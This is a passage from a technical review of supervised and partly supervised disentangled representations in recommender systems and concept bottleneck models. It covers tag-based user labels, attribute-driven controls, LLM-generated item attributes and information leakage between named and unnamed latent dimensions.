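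Films are easier to describe than viewing histories, and people have already described the items in many catalogues. Shops list brands and prices, readers file books on named shelves, and film fans attach tags. A simple rule then applies these item attributes to users: someone who mostly watches horror films probably likes horror. *Tagommenders* (Sen, Vig and Riedl, 2009) used this idea before the VAE was introduced, and predicted which items users would like from their inferred preferences for tags.

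*Disentangling Preference Representations for Recommendation Critiquing with β-VAE* (Nema, Karatzoglou and Radlinski, 2021) used such a rule to assign meanings to chosen latent dimensions of a recommender. The method, which also circulated as "Untangle", is the closest counterpart in recommendation to the experiments with a hundred labelled pictures.

### From a table of tags to labels for users

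Their main data set, MovieLens-20M, comes with a table called the tag genome, which gives each film a score between 0 and 1 for every tag. *Toy Story*, for example, has 0.96 for "children", 0.70 for "funny" and 0.04 for "horror". Nema and colleagues used the scores of 10,381 films and turned them into labels for users in four steps:

1. They kept the 100 tags with the highest average score across all films.
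2. Many of these tags meant nearly the same thing, such as "sad" and "melancholy". They therefore grouped the tags into 20 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that here puts tags together if they have similar scores across the films, and named each cluster by hand.
3. For each film, they averaged the scores of the tags in a cluster. A film received the cluster's label if the average was above 0.5.
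4. A user received the label if at least half of the films the user had rated carried it.

The "funny" cluster contains the tags "comedy", "funny", "goofy" and "very funny". If a film scores 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 on these tags, its average is 0.6 and it counts as funny. A user who has rated 40 films gets the "funny" label if 21 of them are funny, but not if only 19 are.

| Cluster | Some of its tags | Films with the label | Users with the label |
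|---|---|---|---|
| Action | action, fight scenes, special effects | 1,292 | 9,932 |
| Funny | comedy, goofy, very funny | 1,326 | 1,360 |
| Romantic | love story, destiny, feel-good | 1,061 | 1,816 |
| Sad | bleak, enigmatic, loneliness, reflective | 1,620 | 1,913 |
| Suspense | betrayal, murder, secrets, tense | 1,172 | 1,514 |
| Violence | brutality, vengeance, cult classic | 1,419 | 4,282 |

Because a label requires half of a user's history to have the attribute, it measures how concentrated their viewing is, which is only loosely related to how much they like the attribute. The table has about as many funny films as action films, yet seven times as many users have the action label. The rule is hardest to meet for rare tastes. In a collection of GoodReads book ratings, where Nema and colleagues used shelf names as attributes, 2,730 books had the horror label but only 232 of 124,411 readers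 did. A devoted horror reader would not get the label if horror made up less than half of their reading history.

### The objective with a supervised part

The model represents each user by 16 numbers in two parts. The supervised dimensions $c$ include one dimension for each chosen attribute, and the remaining dimensions $z$ have no labels. The encoder produces both from the user's history $x_u$, and the decoder uses both to score the films. Training maximises

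$$\mathcal{L}(x_u) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z,c|x_u)}\big[\log p(x_u|z,c)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z,c|x_u)\,\|\,p(z,c)\big) - \gamma\,\ell(c,a).$$

Here $\ell(c,a)$ is the cross-entropy that Locatello and colleagues used for pictures, now applied to yes-or-no labels for people. For each attribute $i$, it compares the encoder's mean $c_i$ with $a_i$, which is 1 if the user has the label and 0 otherwise. For users without labels, training leaves out the last term. (The published formula has a plus sign before $\gamma$, which would reward wrong predictions and must be a slip.)

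The loss pushes $c_i$ above zero for users who have the label and below zero for those who don't. It does not specify how much higher $c_i$ should be for a keen fan than for a mild one.

Sixteen dimensions are too few for each of the 20 clusters to have its own. Nema and colleagues list the six in the table as examples and later adjust the same six. If only those six are supervised, the other ten dimensions are unsupervised.

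### What the labels bought

Nema and colleagues labelled fewer than 1 per cent of users and measured DCI disentanglement against the chosen attributes. They used Liang and colleagues' model as the standard VAE in the comparison.

| Data set | Disentanglement: standard VAE | β-VAE | Supervised β-VAE | NDCG@100: standard VAE | β-VAE | Supervised β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 0.361 | 0.745 | 0.825 | 0.405 | 0.411 | 0.415 |
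| MovieLens-20M | 0.245 | 0.501 | 0.801 | 0.411 | 0.407 | 0.403 |
| GoodReads comics | 0.164 | 0.329 | 0.902 | 0.439 | 0.443 | 0.430 |
| GoodReads children's books | 0.308 | 0.484 | 0.823 | 0.404 | 0.415 | 0.413 |

Completeness improved even more on MovieLens-20M, from 0.298 for the plain β-VAE to 0.719. This gain is more useful to someone who wants a single control for suspense.

Supervision reduces ranking accuracy only slightly. On MovieLens-20M, NDCG@100 fell from 0.411 with the standard VAE to 0.403 with the supervised model, about 2 per cent, and on two of the other data sets the supervised model ranked better. But all the models in this comparison had only 16 latent dimensions. Liang and colleagues reported 0.426 with 200 dimensions on nearly the same data, so some of the accuracy lost in making a model interpretable may come from using so few dimensions.

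The disentanglement scores warrant more caution, because they measure agreement with the attributes used to train the supervised model but not the plain β-VAE.

Varying the number of labels gives the most direct evidence of how little supervision is enough. On MovieLens-20M, disentanglement was 0.81 with all 39,857 labels, 0.73 with about 250, and 0.501 for the β-VAE, which used none. About 250 labels therefore gave roughly three quarters of the gain from using all of them. On comics, disentanglement was 0.75 with 125 labels and 0.90 with all of them. Each figure is an average over five runs. Nema and colleagues put the requirement at around 100 labels per attribute.

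### Few labels from a very large table

Those 250 labels took far more than 250 facts to produce. The average user in the data rated about 73 films, so each label summarizes roughly 73 facts about whether a film is, say, funny. For 250 users, that is about 18,000 facts per attribute, though many concern the same popular films.

The facts come from a table with a value in every cell. GroupLens (2015), the research group that runs MovieLens, reports that it contains 12 million relevance scores across 1,100 tags. According to GroupLens' *ml 20m README* (2016), a machine-learning algorithm computed the scores from users' tags, ratings and written reviews. According to GroupLens' *genome 2021 readme*, the data for a later version include survey answers in which users judged how far a tag applies to a film. So the attribute table rests on a good deal of human judgement. It also isn't entirely independent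 of the interaction data, because film ratings were used both to compute the table and to train the recommender.

Anyone who has such a table can label all 136,677 users with no extra work, so there is little reason to stop at 250. Needing only a few labels would reduce the work if users supplied them by stating their own tastes, a possibility that Nema and colleagues mention but do not explore. Such labels would probably be harder to learn from. The experiment labelled people whose viewing was unusually one-sided, whereas people who volunteer that they like horror may have watched little of it.

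The experiment also used labels to select models. Nema and colleagues chose their final models by NDCG and disentanglement on a validation set containing a tenth of the users, and computing disentanglement requires attribute labels for those users. Locatello and colleagues instead held back part of their small labelled sample for this purpose. Nema and colleagues' experiment shows that the loss needs few labelled users to shape the latent dimensions, but not whether someone with only 250 labels in all could have chosen equally good values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

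### Multiplying a taste by eight

To test control, Nema and colleagues encoded each test user's history, multiplied the dimension for one attribute by a number $g$ between −8 and 8, and decoded the altered vector to get a new ranking. They counted every film with the attribute as relevant and computed recall in the top 5, 10 and 20. Their version of recall divides by the length of the list when there are more relevant films than places. More than a thousand films have each attribute, so recall in the top 10 is the share of those ten films that have it.

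They plotted this share against $g$, averaged over all test users. The β-VAE has no named dimensions, so for each attribute they moved the dimension a classifier relied on most to predict it. The supervised model's curves covered a much wider range than the β-VAE's, from almost no films with the attribute to almost only films with it. The difference was clearest for suspense in films and mystery in comics, which the β-VAE gave little control over. The share changed little once $g$ went below −8 or above 8.

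Multiplication is an awkward way to ask for more of something, because its effect depends on the sign of the number it starts from. Suppose three users have different values on the horror dimension:

| User | Value | Times 8 | Times −8 | Plus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horror fan | 1.5 | 12 | −12 | 3.5 |
| Indifferent | 0.05 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 2.05 |
| Avoids horror | −0.5 | −4 | 4 | 1.5 |

Multiplying the dimension by 8 gives the horror fan more horror and the person who avoids horror even less, but barely affects the indifferent user. Adding 2 moves all three in the same direction, and setting the dimension to a fixed value, as Bhargav does, would too. A value of 12 is also far outside the range the decoder was trained on, because the penalty keeps the dimensions close to a standard normal distribution during training.

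If half the users had positive values and half had negative ones, they would move in opposite directions, and the average curve would stay near the middle however well the dimension worked. The average can run from nearly 0 to nearly 1 only if almost all users have the same sign, which would be odd for a dimension trained to be positive for fans and negative for other people. The curves are good evidence that the supervised dimension strongly affects its attribute, but they don't show that a particular user who asks for more horror would get it.

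The curves also measure only the attribute that was changed, so a system that recommended the same ten suspense films to everyone would score perfectly. Nema and colleagues address this with two invented users, each with 20 hand-picked films, for whom they raised the attribute's value instead of multiplying it. For the user with children's films, the top recommendation changed from *Yellow Submarine* to *Jurassic Park* when they asked for more action, and to *The Dark Crystal* when they asked for more violence. The action fan who asked for something funnier got *From Dusk Till Dawn*. These recommendations reflect the rest of each user's profile, but they are single films for two people.

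Nema and colleagues also argue that the named dimensions can explain recommendations. They encoded each film as if it were a user's entire history and compared the result with the vectors of people who had watched it. In the supervised model, the similarity came mostly from the named dimensions, while in the standard VAE no part of the vector dominated. But the system ranks films with its decoder, which uses all 16 dimensions and never computes this similarity. An explanation that mentions only the named dimensions could therefore leave out why a film ranked highly.

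A continuous control that can turn an attribute up or down, and needs only a few hundred labelled users, is a clear advance over older critiquing systems, which needed attributes for the whole data set and could only switch an attribute off. With recommenders that separate tastes without labels, such as MacridVAE, from *Learning Disentangled Representations for Recommendation* (2019), someone has to work out afterwards what each part represents.

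### A vector for each attribute

A single number works for attributes that vary by degree, such as how funny or sad a film is. It doesn't work for brand, because a shop may sell 2,000 brands and they have no natural order. Some designs therefore give each attribute a vector.

Cui, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangled Item Representation for Recommender Systems*, build an item out of shared parts. Every attribute value, such as the category "women's blouses", has its own vector, which all the items with that value use. Items in the same category would then be identical, so each also gets one of a set of "implicit attribute" vectors, which have no predefined meaning. The user's score for item $q$ is a product:

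$$x_{u,q} = x_{u,e^1}\,x_{u,e^2}\cdots x_{u,e^N}\,x_{u,i},$$

where $x_{u,e^k}$ is the user's preference for the item's value of attribute $k$, and $x_{u,i}$ is the preference for its implicit attribute. Training alternates between two steps. One improves the vectors while each item keeps its implicit attribute, and the other reassigns the implicit attributes so that no two items have the same combination.

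Cui and colleagues used two sets of Amazon purchases, and in practice category was the only named attribute, because the data recorded no other attribute for every item. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the system scores the item a user bought last above a random item the user has not bought. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the results for a model that processes purchases in order.

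| How the model represents an item | Clothing | Electronics |
|---|---|---|
| One vector per item | 0.678 | 0.752 |
| Item vector with a category vector attached | 0.707 | 0.762 |
| Two implicit attributes, no category | 0.663 | 0.819 |
| Category and one implicit attribute | 0.757 | 0.855 |

The full design did best on both data sets. On electronics, about two thirds of its improvement over the plain model remained when no named attribute was used, so most of the improvement came from letting items share vectors. On clothing, sharing vectors without the category made the model slightly worse, so the category accounted for the whole gain.

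Sharing also helps with new products, because the model can use what it has learned about their category when they have little history. For items that appeared fewer than five times in training, AUC rose from 0.518 to 0.662 on clothing and from 0.590 to 0.649 on electronics.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-driven Disentangled Representation Learning for Multimodal Recommendation*, divide the vectors of both users and items into chunks of 32 numbers for price, popularity, brand and category. Their model, AD-DRL, also learns from product reviews and images. The score is a sum of one term per attribute,

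$$s_{u,i} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma\big(v_u^k\cdot v_i^k\big),$$

where $v_u^k$ and $v_i^k$ are the chunks of the user and the item for attribute $k$, and $\sigma$ is a smooth function that keeps each term positive. Anyone can read off how much each attribute contributed. For one product that two people had bought, price contributed most to one buyer's score and brand to the other's. Since the terms are the score, this explanation is more faithful than a similarity that the system doesn't use for ranking.

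Whether the term for price reflects only price is another matter. Three additional losses shape the chunks:

- A classifier has to tell from a chunk which attribute it belongs to.
- Chunks for the same attribute have to be similar across the item's identity, reviews and images.
- A chunk has to predict the item's own value, such as its price level.

The classifier should label the price chunk "price" whatever the item costs, so a constant marker in the chunk would be enough for it to classify correctly. Predicting the item's price from the price chunk does put price information there, but nothing keeps that information out of the brand chunk.

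To test control over the recommendations, Li and colleagues picked 100 users who had always bought inexpensive baby products and multiplied the price term in these users' scores by 2, 1, 0.5, 0 and −1. Doubling it led to even cheaper recommendations, and reversing its sign brought in some expensive ones. Setting it to zero widened the range of prices, but the recommendations were still mostly cheap. Li and colleagues suggest this was because the brand chunk, which was still active, carried information about price.

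Multiplication makes more sense here than it did for Nema and colleagues, because every term is positive and the multiplier sets how much an attribute matters. Doubling the price term gives more weight to the user's taste in prices, which means cheaper goods for one person and more expensive ones for another, so a request for something cheaper needs a different control.

The attributes also improved accuracy. The additional losses raised NDCG over the top 20 places from 0.0550 to 0.0588 on baby products, from 0.1375 to 0.1435 on toys and from 0.0741 to 0.0756 on sports goods.

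*Dual-disentangle Framework for Diversified Sequential Recommendation* (2025) splits a representation into a part related to item category and a part intended to be free of it. A network predicts the category from each part, and training makes this easy for the first part and as hard as possible for the second. The purpose is more varied recommendations, but the same method might have kept price out of AD-DRL's brand chunk.

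### Choosing the attributes

All these methods depend on how good and how complete the attribute table is, and a table that works well for a shop's search page may be a poor source of controls.

The most basic problem is availability. Tags that users attach freely are sparse and noisy. A tag may apply to a film even if no one has added it, and *DOCENT* (2021) notes that some films have votes for both "funny" and "not funny". MovieLens-20M has about 465,000 uses of tags for 27,278 films, or 17 per film on average, so the tag genome had to be computed. Even the genome scores that Nema and colleagues used cover only about half of the 20,720 films in their data. Similar tables are scarce outside film. *The tag genome dataset for books* (2022) presents one for books, based on a survey in which readers rated how well tags applied.

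Grading matters because people ask for different degrees of an attribute. Nema and colleagues contrast the light action of *Bad Boys* with the intense action of *John Wick*, but their labels discard this difference: a film that scores 0.55 for action gets the same label as one that scores 0.95. The dimension is continuous because the network is, and nobody checked whether its middle values correspond to moderate action. AD-DRL similarly loses the order of prices. It sorts them into five levels but treats the levels as unrelated classes, so the penalty for mistaking the cheapest level for the next one up is the same as for mistaking it for the most expensive.

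An attribute must also mean something to the person who will use the control. *Multi-Task End-to-End Training Improves Conversational Recommendation* (2023) describes one version of the tag genome, whose 1,129 tags include genres such as "horror", plot elements such as "alien invasion", opinions such as "boring", and general facts such as "based on a book". A user might well want a control for "alien invasion", but one for "boring" would be of little use. Nema and colleagues screened the shelf names from GoodReads by hand and removed those, such as "one-word-title", that all three of them independently judged uninformative.

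Their automatic selection of film tags has a less obvious drawback. Choosing the tags with the highest average score favours those that apply a little to almost every film, so "alien invasion" would have had little chance of being chosen. Clustering then makes the names less precise. The "violence" cluster includes "cult classic", and the "sad" cluster includes "enigmatic", so a user who asked for less violence might also lose some cult films that are not violent.

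Finally, the attribute has to influence what people choose. The encoder's only input is the user's history. If nobody picks books by the number of words in the title, the history contains no such preference for a dimension to represent, and labels can't create one. An attribute that every item shares is equally useless. The baby products that Li and colleagues used all belong to one category, so the chunk for category had no differences to represent.

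### Attributes from language models

Language models now make it much cheaper to fill in an attribute table, including the subjective attributes that shops rarely record. For example, Lee, Jeon and colleagues (*Leveraging Generative AI for Automated Item Metadata*, 2025) used generative AI to produce item metadata for a large media service, where labels such as title and genre often miss finer preferences such as mood.

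The most direct comparison with human labellers is *LLM-Powered Nuanced Video Attribute Annotation for Enhanced Recommendations* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a Google study in which short videos were labelled for "vibes" such as authentic, calming or inspiring. Internal experts discussed examples until they agreed, and their answers served as the standard. On one subtle attribute, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 78 per cent of the videos that had it, and 85 per cent of the videos it picked were correct. Crowd workers found 54 per cent, and 77 per cent of their picks were correct. The workers came from outside vendors and worked within a limited budget, so better-trained people might have done better.

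Much of the human effort in this system goes into defining the attributes. An early prompt for "authentic" wrongly excluded some video diaries because they were heavily edited, so the team rewrote it to give more weight to whether the creator came across as genuine. The expensive model labels up to about a million videos a day, and small networks trained on its labels handle the rest. In live tests, recommendations that used one of the attributes raised the share of users who created content by 0.49 per cent and satisfied viewing by 0.21 per cent. The system automatically determines when to offer videos with a given vibe, so these gains show that the attribute helps predict what people want, but they are not evidence about user control.

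Asking a language model for tags without further guidance works badly. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgenticTagger* that a model may write "Blues music" for one album and "Blues great hits" for another, and that most of the resulting tags occur only once in the catalogue, which is too few to define a taste. Instead, they have a strong model draft a small vocabulary, which many copies of a faster model try to apply to the items, reporting those that don't fit. The strong model then revises the vocabulary. The method works from broad terms to narrow ones, so an album might get "Rock", "Glam Rock" and "Proto Punk". This fixes the problem that Nema and colleagues solved by clustering, and Xie and colleagues also use the terms for critiquing. But the model must pick a single best term at each level, so an album that is equally rock and blues loses one of those labels, and the terms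 don't show how strongly they apply.

Language models sometimes produce wrong or irrelevant tags, and the tags don't show how strongly they apply to an item. *LLM4Tag* (2025) addresses both problems by training a model to predict whether a tag is relevant to an item and using the model's confidence as a relevance score. Confidence is an imperfect substitute for degree because a model can have high confidence that a film is only slightly funny.

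In *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations*, Öncel, Jeong and colleagues (2026) let users edit a written profile instead of using a named dimension. One model describes each film from its trailer, and another condenses the descriptions of a user's films into a short profile of the user's tastes. A text encoder turns this profile into a vector, and training aligns that vector with the user vector of an ordinary recommender.

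Item attributes still supply the supervision. Before the alignment, the encoder learns to predict the mix of tags in the user's history by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{tag}} = \tfrac12\,\big\|\sqrt{\hat p_{\mathrm{tag}}}-\sqrt{p_{\mathrm{tag}}}\big\|^2,$$

where $p_{\mathrm{tag}}$ gives each tag's share of all the tags in the history and $\hat p_{\mathrm{tag}}$ is the prediction. If horror accounts for 4 of a user's 16 genre tags, its share is 0.25. This keeps the information that a cut-off at half the history throws away, and it works for people with mixed tastes.

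The drop in accuracy depends heavily on the data. On MovieLens-20M, NDCG@100 fell from 0.515 for the VAE of Liang and colleagues to 0.496 for the version with a text profile. On music data, the score of the strongest original model fell from 0.462 to 0.323. Öncel and colleagues call the drop modest, which is a fair description of the film results but hardly of the music results.

To test control, they had a language model add or remove one genre in the profile and measured the change in that genre's share of the top 20 films. Removing a genre worked well, but adding one worked much better for some genres than for others. Drama's share was hard to change in either direction, probably because half of all the films are labeled drama and many of those have other genres too. Documentaries had the opposite problem, since only four users in the test had watched any. A dimension for such an attribute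 would presumably have the same problem, however many labels it had.

They also rewrote "enjoys horror" as "dislikes horror". A model trained on profiles that listed only likes did not respond consistently, but one trained on profiles that also listed dislikes, taken from ratings of two stars or less, recommended less horror. In the user labels of Nema and colleagues, a 0 for horror can mean either that someone hates horror films or that they have never tried one.

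## The dimensions left without a name

A recommender like Nema and colleagues' needs unlabelled dimensions as well as named ones. Two people with the same values for suspense, violence and the other named dimensions may differ in how much they like subtitles or old films, and a decoder that received only the named dimensions would give both the same recommendations.

More labels reduce the problem but rarely remove it. In *Semi-Disentangled Representation Learning in Recommendation System*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) give the example of two friends who watch the same animated film, one because she likes animation and the other because she invited him, which no catalogue records. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) measured how much accuracy a model can lose when it leaves out unlabelled factors. A model that had to identify birds in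 photographs from 22 labelled features, such as black wings, was right 47.6 per cent of the time. A similar model with 500 unlabelled numbers added was right 73.3 per cent of the time.

### MacridVAE: every dimension starts unnamed

Researchers at Alibaba and Tsinghua University designed MacridVAE, the model in *Learning Disentangled Representations for Recommendation*, for people who buy, say, bags and phones for unrelated reasons. It uses no labels. It learns a vector $h_i$ for each item and $K$ further vectors $m_k$, called prototypes, each at the centre of one kind of item, or "concept". The probability that item $i$ belongs to concept $k$ is

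$$p(k\,|\,i) = \frac{\exp\big(\cos(h_i, m_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k'}\exp\big(\cos(h_i, m_{k'})/\tau\big)}, \qquad \tau = 0.1.$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. With two prototypes, a bag that has a cosine of 0.9 with one and 0.6 with the other belongs to the first with probability 0.95. When the researchers used the plain inner product instead of the cosine, most items ended up in a single concept.

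Each user gets $K$ separate vectors of $d$ numbers. The encoder computes the vector for bags, for example, from only the bags in the user's history, and the decoder uses it only to score bags. A β-VAE penalty then pushes the dimensions within each vector towards independence, in the hope that one will hold the preferred size and another the preferred colour. Item vectors have the same $d$ dimensions in the same order.

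Finding out what a dimension does is harder here than with pictures. A decoder can draw a heart for any latent vector, but a shop has no item at most points of the latent space. The researchers therefore look for a sequence of real items. They start from one item, with vector $h_*$, and find the range over which dimension $j$ can vary before a different prototype becomes the closest. They divide this range into $B$ intervals with roughly equal numbers of items, and pick one item from each so as to maximise

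$$\sum_{t} e^{\cos(h_{i_t,-j},\,h_{*,-j})/\tau} + \gamma\sum_{t<t'} e^{\cos(h_{i_t,-j},\,h_{i_{t'},-j})/\tau},$$

where $-j$ means every dimension except $j$. The first sum favours items that otherwise resemble the starting item, and the second favours items that otherwise resemble one another. Trying every combination would take too long, so a beam search builds the sequence one item at a time and keeps only the most promising partial sequences.

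Some of the smoothness of these sequences comes from the search, which chooses items so that dimension $j$ rises at every step and the other dimensions stay nearly constant, whatever dimension $j$ represents. Only a person looking at the items can tell whether the rise corresponds to anything. The sequences are also weaker evidence of control than they seem, because changing a user's vector would re-rank the whole catalogue, including items the search would not have chosen.

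The researchers inspected a model with seven concepts and ten dimensions, trained on clicks from seven categories of Alibaba's shop. They show six sequences. In one the bags change in size, in another they change in colour, and a third runs from chicken through beef and mutton to seafood. The size and colour dimensions each appear in two sequences, so the six cover at most four of the ten dimensions. A dimension might also mean one thing for bags and another for food, in which case there are 70 combinations of concept and dimension to interpret, and the sequences cover at most six.

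The researchers call these dimensions representative, but they chose ones that people can interpret, and they say that not all the dimensions can be interpreted. They don't say how many can, or how many they looked at. The appendix contains proofs, settings and pseudocode, but no list of dimensions. Citing Locatello and colleagues, they conclude that reliably identifying a good interpretable model requires outside knowledge such as item attributes, and they encourage work on supervised and semi-supervised methods.

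The concepts were easier to name than the dimensions. In a plot, the learned groups of items closely resembled the shop's own categories, although the researchers had helped by setting $K$ to the true number of categories.

The ranking results come from other, larger models. With 100 dimensions per concept and up to 20 concepts, MacridVAE reached an NDCG@100 of 0.425 on MovieLens-20M, compared with 0.411 for the VAE of Liang and colleagues. Such a model can represent each user with as many as 2,000 numbers, and the paper interprets none of them.

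### Setting aside room for the rest

Some later designs reserve dimensions for the unlabelled factors. In their recommender, Chen and colleagues divide each user's and each item's vector into three blocks. The "internal" block has to predict categories, the "external" block has to predict ratings, and the "other" block only helps reconstruct the input. They expect the "other" block to hold unlabelled properties such as a film's director, along with chance influences on what people choose.

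Nothing keeps category information out of the "other" block. Chen and colleagues don't force the blocks to be independent, because they want to preserve related characteristics. The two supervised blocks also overlap, since a user's category labels are computed from the same ratings that the external block predicts. On MovieLens-10M, the design ranked items better than MacridVAE, with an NDCG of 0.157 against 0.114 over the top 15 places, but it also used category labels, which MacridVAE did not have.

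In *Uncovering Semantic Selectivity of Latent Groups in Higher Visual Cortex*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined both labelled and unlabelled latent dimensions. They trained a VAE on brain recordings from two macaques that were looking at pictures of objects. Its 24 latent dimensions form four groups of six. They supervised one group with labels for the object's rotation and another with labels for its category, and left the other two unlabelled. To see what a group represents, they shifted its values and used an image generator to draw a picture that matched the new values.

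In Wang and colleagues' pictures, shifting the rotation group turned every kind of object, though faces turned clockwise and cars anticlockwise. The unlabelled groups behaved less consistently. One changed the appearance of faces and strawberries but hardly affected cars, while the other changed cars and tables but hardly affected faces. In the first group, moving one pair of dimensions changed where a face was looking, but on a strawberry it smoothed the texture and altered the lighting. They conclude that such dimensions have meaning only within one kind of object. They judged the pictures by eye, and the image generator may have added some details. Still, a similar dimension in a recommender could mean "bigger" for bags and something unrelated for phones, so no single word would describe it.

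The model explained 76.6 per cent of the variance in one animal's recordings and 81.9 per cent in the other's, about two points less than a standard VAE in each case. Most of that gap remained when the researchers removed the labels, so the labels accounted for little of it.

### Leakage in both directions

Giving a factor its own dimension doesn't guarantee that the dimension encodes only that factor, or that no other dimension encodes it. If a dimension called "horror" also encodes the user's age, a high value may partly reflect youth, and the name is misleading. If the remaining dimensions also encode the taste for horror, lowering the named one removes only part of that taste, and the decoder may keep recommending horror films. AD-DRL had the second problem: it kept recommending cheap products after its price term was set to zero.

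Most of the experiments on such leakage concern concept bottleneck models. These first predict a set of labelled concepts from the input, such as "black wings", and then predict the final answer from the concepts, such as the species of bird. The concept predictions are usually "soft" scores, such as a probability of 0.8, while the labels are "hard" values of 0 or 1. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information that the soft scores $\hat c$ add about the answer $y$ beyond the hard concepts $c$:

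$$I(y;\hat c\,|\,c) = H(y\,|\,c) - H(y\,|\,\hat c, c).$$

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a model to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both labels were always 0 and gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. A model that used only the meaning of these concepts would be right half the time. Theirs was right 69 per cent of the time, so its concept scores carried at least 0.11 bits of the 1 bit needed to determine the answer.

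They had trained the concept predictor first, without odd/even labels, so the final task can't have caused the leak. A soft score reflects how far a picture lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and a 9 may lie closer to it than a 0. The scores preserve part of the layout of the data, and the second network can learn where the odd digits lie in it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes this effect as a projection of the data onto a few directions that keeps some of its structure.

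Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 helps but doesn't always solve the problem. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, defined by random cuts through the data, can together contain a good deal of information about where each picture lies within the data.

In their next experiment, the answer was the majority value of three independent yes-or-no concepts. The researchers gave a model labels for only two of the concepts and trained all its parts together. Two concepts determine the answer when they agree but leave it a guess when they differ, so knowing only two gives an AUC of 0.875. The model reached 0.999 because it had encoded the third concept in its scores for the other two. Each of those scores predicted the third concept with an AUC of about 0.75.

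Mahinpei and colleagues added a spare dimension with no label to capture the third concept and keep it out of the named dimensions, but they report that this failed. All the named dimensions still carried some information about other concepts, and the spare one sometimes carried information about the two labelled concepts.

They also report that the spare dimension did not consistently match the missing concept, citing its AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4 for predicting that concept. But an unlabelled dimension can point in either direction, so an AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1. If the ± 0.4 is a standard deviation, most runs must have been far from 0.5, and the spare dimension may often have captured the missing concept, sometimes with the direction reversed. The evidence that the labelled concepts leaked is stronger than the evidence that the spare dimension was useless.

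Removing correlations between the dimensions wasn't enough either. In a model that does this, Mahinpei and colleagues could still predict each of three concepts from any of the dimensions. Two quantities can have zero correlation and still depend on each other. For example, a number drawn from a distribution symmetric around zero is uncorrelated with its square, even though it determines the square exactly.

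More recent tests try to measure leakage in realistic models:

- *Shuffled labels.* *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) assigns each picture the concept labels of another picture at random and retrains the model. The labels then carry no information about the picture, so accuracy above chance must come from leakage. The paper's own model showed no sign of it, while an existing model that reads continuous concept scores leaked strongly.
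- *Irrelevant concepts.* *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) ranks the concepts from least to most correlated with the answer, predicts the answer from the first one, then the first two and so on, and averages how far the learned scores outdo the true labels. Accurate concept predictions can still leak by this measure.

### How far the output depends on the unnamed part

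Many newer concept models accept that the labels are incomplete and add a side channel, a set of unlabelled numbers that reaches the final prediction without passing through the concepts. It plays the same role as the remaining dimensions of a partly supervised VAE. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much a model relies on it. They make each prediction $y_x$ as usual, make it again as $\bar y_x$ with the side channel replaced by values unrelated to the input, and count how often the two agree:

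$$\mathrm{SIS} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbb{1}[y_x = \bar y_x]\big].$$

This sidechannel independence score is 1 if removing the unnamed part never changes a prediction. (Debot and Marra say that 1,000 test examples fix a score of 60 per cent to within 2 points with 95 per cent confidence. The inequality they use gives about 4.)

Models trained only for accuracy scored low, even when the task was to add two handwritten digits and the concepts were the digits themselves, which made the side channel unnecessary. The training objective did not reward using the labelled concepts rather than the side channel.

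The form of the final predictor also affects what the unnamed dimensions hold. Suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the two gives this answer, so a model whose last step is a weighted sum has to put a combination of them into the side channel, even though the labels are complete. An unnamed dimension may therefore hold only a combination of named factors.

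Debot and Marra address this by penalising disagreement between the two predictions during training. In a test on celebrity faces, where one model predicted whether a person looks young, the penalty lowered accuracy only from 84.94 to 84.75 per cent, and the heaviest weights moved from unnamed numbers to concepts such as grey hair. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead switches off the whole side channel at random during training, so that the model learns to use the concepts first. Debot and Marra tested a method of this kind and found smaller gains than with their penalty.

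Espinosa Zarlenga argues that not all leakage is a fault. When the labels are incomplete, a model can be accurate only if the missing information gets through, and this leakage is "benign" if it meets two conditions. First, the leftover part $R$ must contain the information the input $X$ carries about the answer $Y$ beyond the concepts $C$, so that $I(Y;R\,|\,C) \approx I(Y;X\,|\,C)$. Second, each concept's contribution to the answer must stay in a known place, where someone can change it.

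The bird model with 500 unlabelled numbers tests this idea. During training, it also had to identify the bird with all 22 concept scores set to their true values, which taught it to respond to corrections. It predicted the concepts about as well as the concept-only model, and correcting them improved its answers. On average, 4.3 of the five heaviest weights for each species matched those of the concept-only model, compared with 2.0 without the extra training. Two concept-only models trained from different random seeds shared 4.5.

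This is good evidence that named dimensions can keep their meaning and remain usable beside a large unnamed part. It is weaker evidence of how much of an answer the named dimensions explain, because 500 smaller weights can together outweigh five large ones. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a concept-only model would offer the same partial explanation and worse answers, which is a fair defence of using the model. Anyone who reads only the 22 concepts still needs to know that the explanation is partial. Debot and Marra note that a model can respond well to corrections and still rely heavily on its side channel, so measuring one does not measure the other.

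### Looking for structure in what remains

If the labelled factors dominate a latent space, removing them may make the other factors easier to see. In *What We Don't C*, Rogers, Croft and colleagues (2025) start from a trained VAE and train a second network, a flow, that gradually turns random normal noise into the VAE's latent vectors. The flow also receives the known labels. If the label gives the digit in a picture, for example, the noise only has to supply the rest. They then run the flow backwards from a real picture's latent vector, with its labels, to get a new vector in which the labelled information is much weaker.

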